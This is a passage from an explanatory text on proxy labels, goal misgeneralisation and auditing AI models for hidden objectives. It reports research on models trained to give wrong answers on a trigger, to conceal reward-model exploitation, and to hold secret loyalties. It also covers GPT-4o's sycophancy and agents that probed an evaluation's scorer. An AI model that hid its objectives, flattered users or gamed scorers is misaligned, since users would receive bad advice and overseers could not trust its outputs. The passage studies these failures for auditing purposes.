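where $\eta(R)$ is how plausible the reward function $R$ was beforehand. The other, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is the same kind of sum over fixed rules of behaviour that pursue nothing. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was goal-directed when it walked reliably to where the goal used to be. For a policy that had memorised its route and got stuck when it started elsewhere,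 the probability was 0.07. The sums quickly become too large to compute in bigger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers relied on watching what the agent did.

Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the same share as the conflicting demonstrations that changed the Charter models' behaviour. A maze game in which the agent had to find a piece of cheese required more variation. The agent kept heading for the top right corner until the researchers placed the cheese at random within quite a large region around it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the CoinRun experiment, found that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere.

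Langosco's team trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The rewards had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from the network and its training method.

### Two parts of one agent

Langosco and colleagues also looked inside the CoinRun agent, which consists of an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward and whose predictions the actor learns from during training. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin and some without. It predicted much higher reward at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

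To test whether the agent's goal was to reach the wall at the end, the researchers made the wall permeable. The critic's prediction peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin had always been, but the actor walked through the wall all 114 times it got there and kept moving right. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, so anyone who inferred the goal from the critic alone would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

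*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning on the changed levels without reward information, and reports that it generalised to the correct goal. The agent can learn from such levels that the coin and the end of the level can be in different places, but not which of them earned the points in training. The preference for the coin must therefore have come from the method or its designers.

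### Language models built to give wrong answers

Researchers who deliberately train a flaw into a model can check whether an inspection finds it. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions, producing 96 models. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains "Alice" and makes a systematic error when it contains "Bob". On addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, for example, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

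They then trained probes on the activations to see whether the model still represents the correct answer when it gives Bob's wrong one. They trained the probes only on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on hard questions in Bob's.

In Alice's contexts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on these labels can learn to detect either. Probes on the middle layers usually still tracked the truth in Bob's contexts, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe worked nearly as well as at the best layer, which they could identify using only Alice's questions.

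They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. As in the weak-to-strong experiments, they then measured how much of a performance gap each probe recovered. Here the gap is between a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels, which scored 0.53, and one trained on true labels in Alice's contexts, which scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training ones.

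This method needs access to activations and correct labels for the easy questions. Contrast-consistent search, which learns from consistency instead of labels, recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the data, including Bob's, even though its main appeal is that it can learn from questions nobody can label.

A second method flagged suspicious answers instead of correcting them. It recorded how probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, then flagged answers where the probes responded unusually. On average, it ranked one of Bob's hard questions as more unusual than one of Alice's about 95% of the time.

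These results are encouraging but come from a favourable case. Fine-tuning had added Bob's errors to models that could already answer many of the questions correctly, and the same model gave correct answers in other contexts. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might instead always use a mechanism that gives false answers only on questions nobody can check.

### Present in the activations but unused

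Even if a probe finds the right answer in Bob's contexts, the model may not use that answer. Suppose the support company's model works out whether a reply is accurate while reading it, but then marks replies by tone. A probe for accuracy could score perfectly even though accuracy had no influence on the marks.

To find out whether the model uses a direction in its activations, researchers change the activations along it and observe the output. Mallen and colleagues used a reflection. If $h$ is the activation, $\mu$ the average activation and $w$ the probe's direction, with length 1, the new activation is

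$$h' = h - 2\langle h - \mu,\ w \rangle\, w.$$

If the average activation measures 2 along this direction, an activation that measures 5 is changed to measure −1, as far below the average as it was above. Everything else about the activation stays the same. If the model uses the direction to distinguish true from false, its answers should change.

The effect depended on how the researchers found the direction. One probe used the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, and another used logistic regression. The two probes recovered nearly the same share of the gap on Bob's hard questions (69% and 68%), but reflecting activations along the first probe's direction affected the model's answers far more. Two directions can therefore be about equally good for reading an answer even if the model depends on one much more than the other.

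Interventions can also be hard to interpret. Reflecting activations in early layers made the answers random for every kind of probe, probably because the altered activations were unlike anything the rest of the network had learned to process. In the middle layers, where the probes generalised best, the effects were fairly small. If a model stores the same information in several places, changing one of them may have little effect, so the model could still be using the information even when the effect is weak.

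### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Mallen and colleagues knew what they were looking for, but an auditor may not know what a model has learned. In 2025, Anthropic asked four human teams to investigate a model whose developers had trained it to exploit systematic errors in reward models and to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) so that other researchers could study it.

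Researchers first trained a model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations and needless decimal places. They then trained it to prefer replies that exploited these biases, but left five of them out. The model came to exploit those five more as well, which suggests that it had learned a general objective rather than a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this objective.

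The last stage worked so well that two techniques from the original audit revealed almost nothing about the biases in the replication. Both techniques get a model to write as someone other than the assistant, by having it compose the user's next message or continue a third-person description of the assistant. In the original audit, they revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

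The researchers had more success with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features. Among the 20 most active features, they found one that responds wherever the model exploits a bias, such as by adding a stray decimal or an appeal to vote. It also responds to the documents about reward models, but it responds to chemistry and other technical subjects too. The researchers searched for it in conversations from the model's own training data, which an outside auditor would not have. They did not test whether changing the feature would change the behaviour, and they say they don't know whether finding it would have led an auditing team to the objective.

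In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested such tools on a larger scale. They trained 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. Half of the models learned their behaviour from chats that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. An automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour in each audit. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

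| What the investigator could do | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Also read summaries and transcripts from an existing automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Also choose the reply's first words, have the model write the user's side, or have it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Do one of the same three things with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
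| Also push the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool did not need access to the model's activations. Across five tools that did, average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but it hardly changed on those that had learned from chats. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

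How the models were trained mattered as much as which tool was used. The best tool, prompting for plain text continuations, succeeded in more than 80% of audits of the models trained on documents. Since its average over all 56 models was 58%, it must have succeeded in only about 31% of audits of the models trained on chats. Most real training data resemble neither the documents nor the chats, so it's hard to say which figure better predicts how well the tool would work on a product.

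Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied models that use a fact but deny knowing it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. Choosing the first words of the model's reply was the most effective way to elicit the hidden knowledge in all of their settings. On AuditBench, this did not help the investigator unless a second model supplied the prompts, perhaps because the AuditBench researchers had trained their models to resist this technique.

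### Planted objectives may be too easy to find

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to distrust successes on planted objectives. The researchers examined 33 models that they or others had fine-tuned, each on a single narrow subject. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each model and through the same model before fine-tuning, then averaged the difference between the two sets of activations on the first five tokens.

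The texts were unrelated to the subject of the fine-tuning, but the difference often revealed that subject. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the difference translated into words such as "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers added the difference to the activations of a model trained to express a love of cats and asked for a joke about a barista, the reply mentioned a cosy cat coffee. An automated investigator given this information identified the broad subject more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the model, and specific details over 30 times better.

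In another intervention, the researchers removed the difference from the activations. The model then did worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, so it had been using the difference even where it was irrelevant. The researchers suspect that the model overfits, learning that the fine-tuning subject is always relevant because every training example concerned it. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the planted objective less well.

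An unwanted goal learned from a large and varied training set would probably not leave such an obvious trace. The investigators also needed a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, which a company has for its own models but an outside auditor usually doesn't.

### Features that depend on the random seed

Sparse autoencoders are more ambitious than probes, because they are meant to list everything a model represents, so that people could search the list for unwanted goals. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training penalises reconstruction errors, but there are no labels for which directions match what the model represents.

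Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. They matched the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions and 0 perpendicular). Only 42% of features were shared for the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% for autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

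Some unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and dictionaries trained with an older method overlapped more. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

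Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked what the unmatched features are. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This rate is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably in part because the dictionaries were smaller. Most features appeared in either nearly every dictionary or almost none.

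To test how much each group matters, the researchers deleted features from both. Unstable features are active less often, so the researchers deleted four of them for every stable one. Deleting stable features still did far more damage, both to the reconstruction of the activations and to GPT-2's ability to predict the next word when it ran on the altered reconstruction. Automatic explanations of the unstable features more often mention word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

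The unstable features were not simply noise, however. Although the individual directions differed from one dictionary to the next, together they filled much the same region of the activation space. Suppose one dictionary has three perpendicular features, written (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2).$$

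The directions in the second set are also perpendicular, and the two sets can express the same activations. But the best match between the two sets has a cosine similarity of only 0.67, so by the usual threshold they share no features. This is the same ambiguity as with rotated size and brightness. In the researchers' artificial data, where the true features were known, the autoencoders likewise recovered the region but not the individual directions.

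They also pooled features from several dictionaries and built a new one from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary, so choosing stable features need not make reconstruction much worse. But the deletion tests measured average effects on ordinary text. A feature that matters only in rare situations, as one for a hidden objective might, could have little effect on those averages, so an auditor who kept only stable features with large average effects could discard it.

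## Deployed systems trained on the labels that existed

Organisations often train working systems on whatever their records contain, and they usually kept those records for another purpose, such as billing. Auditors of planted objectives, by contrast, know that somebody chose the objective.

### Health costs as a label for illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so the health systems use algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used tool at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outside researchers, they had the tool's inputs, predictions and training label, as well as the patients' later health records.

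The tool was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its label was the total cost of each patient's care in the following year. This was a reasonable choice because sicker people receive more care on average, insurance claims record every cost, and the programmes exist partly to save money.

The tool was good at predicting cost, the label it was trained on. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. Obermeyer and colleagues found a mismatch between the scores and patients' health when they examined the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile, above which the system selected patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients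 with the same score.

The cause was a difference in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, $1,801 less a year was spent on Black patients than on White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons such as poverty, lower trust in the health care system and the way doctors treat Black patients. The developers had left race out of the inputs, but this could not remove an error in the label.

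In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients above that percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%, a widely quoted result. The simulation measured the size of the disparity but not the effect of changing the label, so the researchers also trained three models in the same way on different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model scored highest.

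| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a developer could have justified any of the labels on accuracy. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first label to the last.

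Doctors corrected little of this, although they could consider any patient above the 55th percentile. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the model and inputs but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include similar improvements in a later version.

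Optum, the manufacturer, replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was highly predictive of cost, according to Healthcare Finance News. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism that the model used cost to stand for need. New York regulators asked Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, to stop using the tool or show that there was no problem, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

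Later work supports the original diagnosis. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) compared two simple models that differed only in their label. Training on health instead of cost reduced the gap by 0.47 chronic conditions, compared with an average of 1.35 per patient. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for choosing the least biased of several available labels, and reports that 1,024 patients were enough in this case. Both approaches require a better label to have been recorded. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, since a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it.

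### Inputs that carry the label's errors

Developers who have only the proxy label may be able to reduce the harm by removing inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two models trained to predict cost, using synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model used all the available inputs, while the other used only current health and ignored past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the model with fewer inputs selected more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year, and it also selected more Black patients.

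Their other example, predicting crime from arrests, shows why extra information can hurt. Suppose two people each have two past arrests. Police in the first person's neighbourhood make an arrest for one offence in two, and police in the second's for one in four, so the first has probably committed about four offences and the second about eight. If the average is six and people tend to move halfway back towards it, the first will commit five offences in the next period and the second seven. But police will arrest the first person 2.5 times on average and the second only 1.75 times. A model given the neighbourhood will therefore wrongly rank the first person as the greater risk, while one given only past arrests will rank them equally.

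Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $Y'$ the proxy, $Z$ the doubtful input and $X$ the other inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that leaving out $Z$ reduces the average squared error on the true outcome if

$$\operatorname{sign}\, \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X)] = -\operatorname{sign}\, \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X)],$$

provided that the prediction depends linearly on $Z$. In the example, living in a heavily policed area goes with more arrests but fewer offences once past arrests are fixed. The proxy data show the sign on the right, but the sign on the left depends on the true outcome, which developers seldom have. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting true labels for a small group of people. These could guide the choice of inputs even if there were too few to train a model.

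### Outcomes known only for some people

Sometimes a recorded label is correct but exists only because of an earlier decision. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it lends the money. Researchers call these selective labels. The support assistant that closed conversations before any reviewer could score them created the same problem.

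Courts and banks want to predict the outcome for everyone who comes before them. But as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, a test on the available records measures only

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mu(X))^2 \mid D = 1\big],$$

where $\mu(X)$ is the prediction, $Y$ the outcome, and $D = 1$ means that the judge released the defendant or the bank approved the loan.

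Suppose 100 defendants have identical records on paper. A judge releases the 60 who have relatives in the courtroom, and 6 of them fail to return. The judge detains the other 40, who have less support, and 20 of them would have failed to return. The court's data show a failure rate of 10%, but the rate would have been 26% if the judge had released all 100. A model trained on these data could recommend releasing everyone with such a record, because nobody recorded who had relatives present.

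In medicine, doctors decide whom to test, and so which patients have labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies predicting acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from electrocardiograms (ECGs). A doctor may order further tests for a patient with a normal ECG only because of another worrying sign, such as severe chest pain. The labelled patients with normal ECGs are then unusually ill, and a model can learn to associate a normal ECG with danger. Medical statisticians have long known this problem as verification bias.

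Selective labels can also be proxies. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that courts record re-arrests rather than crimes, and only for people they release. Child welfare agencies record some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the cases they investigate. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists more examples from hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

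The simplest response is to treat the people with labels as if they were the whole population. Researchers have proposed several better ones:

- **Reject inference**, which is popular in lending, estimates the missing outcomes of rejected applicants or gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble them. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes several versions.
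- **Differences in leniency** help if courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, since a lenient judge reveals outcomes that a strict one would have hidden.
- **Expert consistency** fills in a bad outcome where decision-makers nearly always reject a case.
- **Exploration** deliberately approves some cases in order to see what happens.

Reweighting cannot help with people whom nobody ever approves, because there are no outcomes to reweight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard adjustments often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew.

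A more lenient judge's decisions can be more informative. Suppose a second judge sees 100 similar defendants and releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return. If this judge releases everyone the first would have released, the extra 30 defendants account for 12 of the failures, a rate of 40%. No judge releases the last 10, who could add anything from 0 to 10 failures, so the rate for all 100 is between 18% and 28%, a range that includes the true 26%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the choice of judge as an instrumental variable, something that affects who gets a label but not the outcome itself, and examines when this is enough to identify the right prediction.

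Expert consistency would count the last 10 defendants as failures, giving 28%, which is close in this case. But if all the judges share a prejudice, the method builds that prejudice into the labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest using consistency to check whether a model trained on selective labels is likely to be unreliable or discriminatory.

It is hard to tell which correction works best on real data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) tested an evaluation method on intensive-care records, where a laboratory result exists only if a clinician ordered the test. It measured the method's error when the missing results were simulated, but could not do so on the real records. A bank could collect some of the missing outcomes by making a few loans at random and accepting the losses, but releasing defendants at random to collect data would be much harder to justify.

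### Engagement as a label for what people value

Social media companies have plenty of data on what people do but little on what they want to see. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, reposting or spending at least two minutes on a post. Engagement is a proxy label if the goal is to show people posts they value.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited this ranking with 806 US users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

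Users rated the posts the algorithm chose slightly higher overall than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political posts it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological list's political posts. The posts it chose also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side.

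Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it, so the algorithm did well by the company's usual measure of success. That result would be expected if the label and the measure shared the same flaw. But the company may have wanted people's time rather than their approval, in which case the label was not a mistake from its point of view.

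Milli and colleagues simulated a remedy by taking the roughly 20 posts each user had rated and ranking them by the user's answers. The resulting list contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's, mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side and posts that attacked the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts greatly reduced this hostility without increasing the share of posts from the user's own side.

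The audit gives good evidence that engagement and stated preference differ, but the differences in ratings were small, and the remedy had only about 20 posts per user to choose from. The volunteers, who had to install a browser extension, were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study also couldn't measure lasting effects. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months found no significant effect of ranking on political polarisation. Survey answers are partial feedback too, since people may say they want to see posts they would scroll past.

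### User ratings in a chatbot's reward

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, so that it tended to please users at the expense of good advice. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

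OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of why an update made its chat model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Among other changes, the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is often informative, but users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

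A modest change in the weights given to two training signals can reverse what a model learns, even if neither signal changes. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1 - w$, the honest reply scores $0.8 - 0.4w$ and the flattering one $0.5 + 0.4w$. Training favours the honest reply when $w$ is below 0.375 and the flattering one when $w$ is above it.

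People who rate a reply judge only what they can see, as in the theory of partially informed evaluators. A user who asks for advice usually does not yet know whether the advice was good when they rate it.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. But such trials rely on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they could easily share the bias of the new reward signal. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

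OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, to add tests for sycophancy, to give more weight to expert testers and to let some users try new models early. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and that future training would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a measure of what users like, though it gives them more time to find out that advice was bad.

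OpenAI described its explanation of the sycophancy as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial alone. The company did not say how much sycophancy increased or publish a comparison with only the ratings removed, so the ratings are a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

Scoring can also go wrong when no user is involved. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in August 2026 that agents in a security evaluation were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

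### Why nobody can count these failures

Mismatches like these can affect many people, but the cases can't show how common such mismatches are. Researchers seldom publish studies showing that a label worked as intended, and many failures probably go unnoticed.

In each case where researchers measured a mismatch, they had a second source of information, such as blood tests or a survey, and in the GPT-4o case testers had at least an impression. Without a second source, a system can perform badly for years unnoticed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. The label wasn't necessarily the problem, but the failure was hard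 to notice because clinicians see one alert at a time and can't judge a model's overall accuracy from that.

Counting the systems that use a doubtful label would be easier than counting failures. Obermeyer and colleagues note that when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used health risk tools, including the one they studied, it measured accuracy by how well each tool predicted cost. That comparison could not have revealed the bias in any of them. Anyone with the patients' health records could test the other nine the way Obermeyer and colleagues tested the one they studied.
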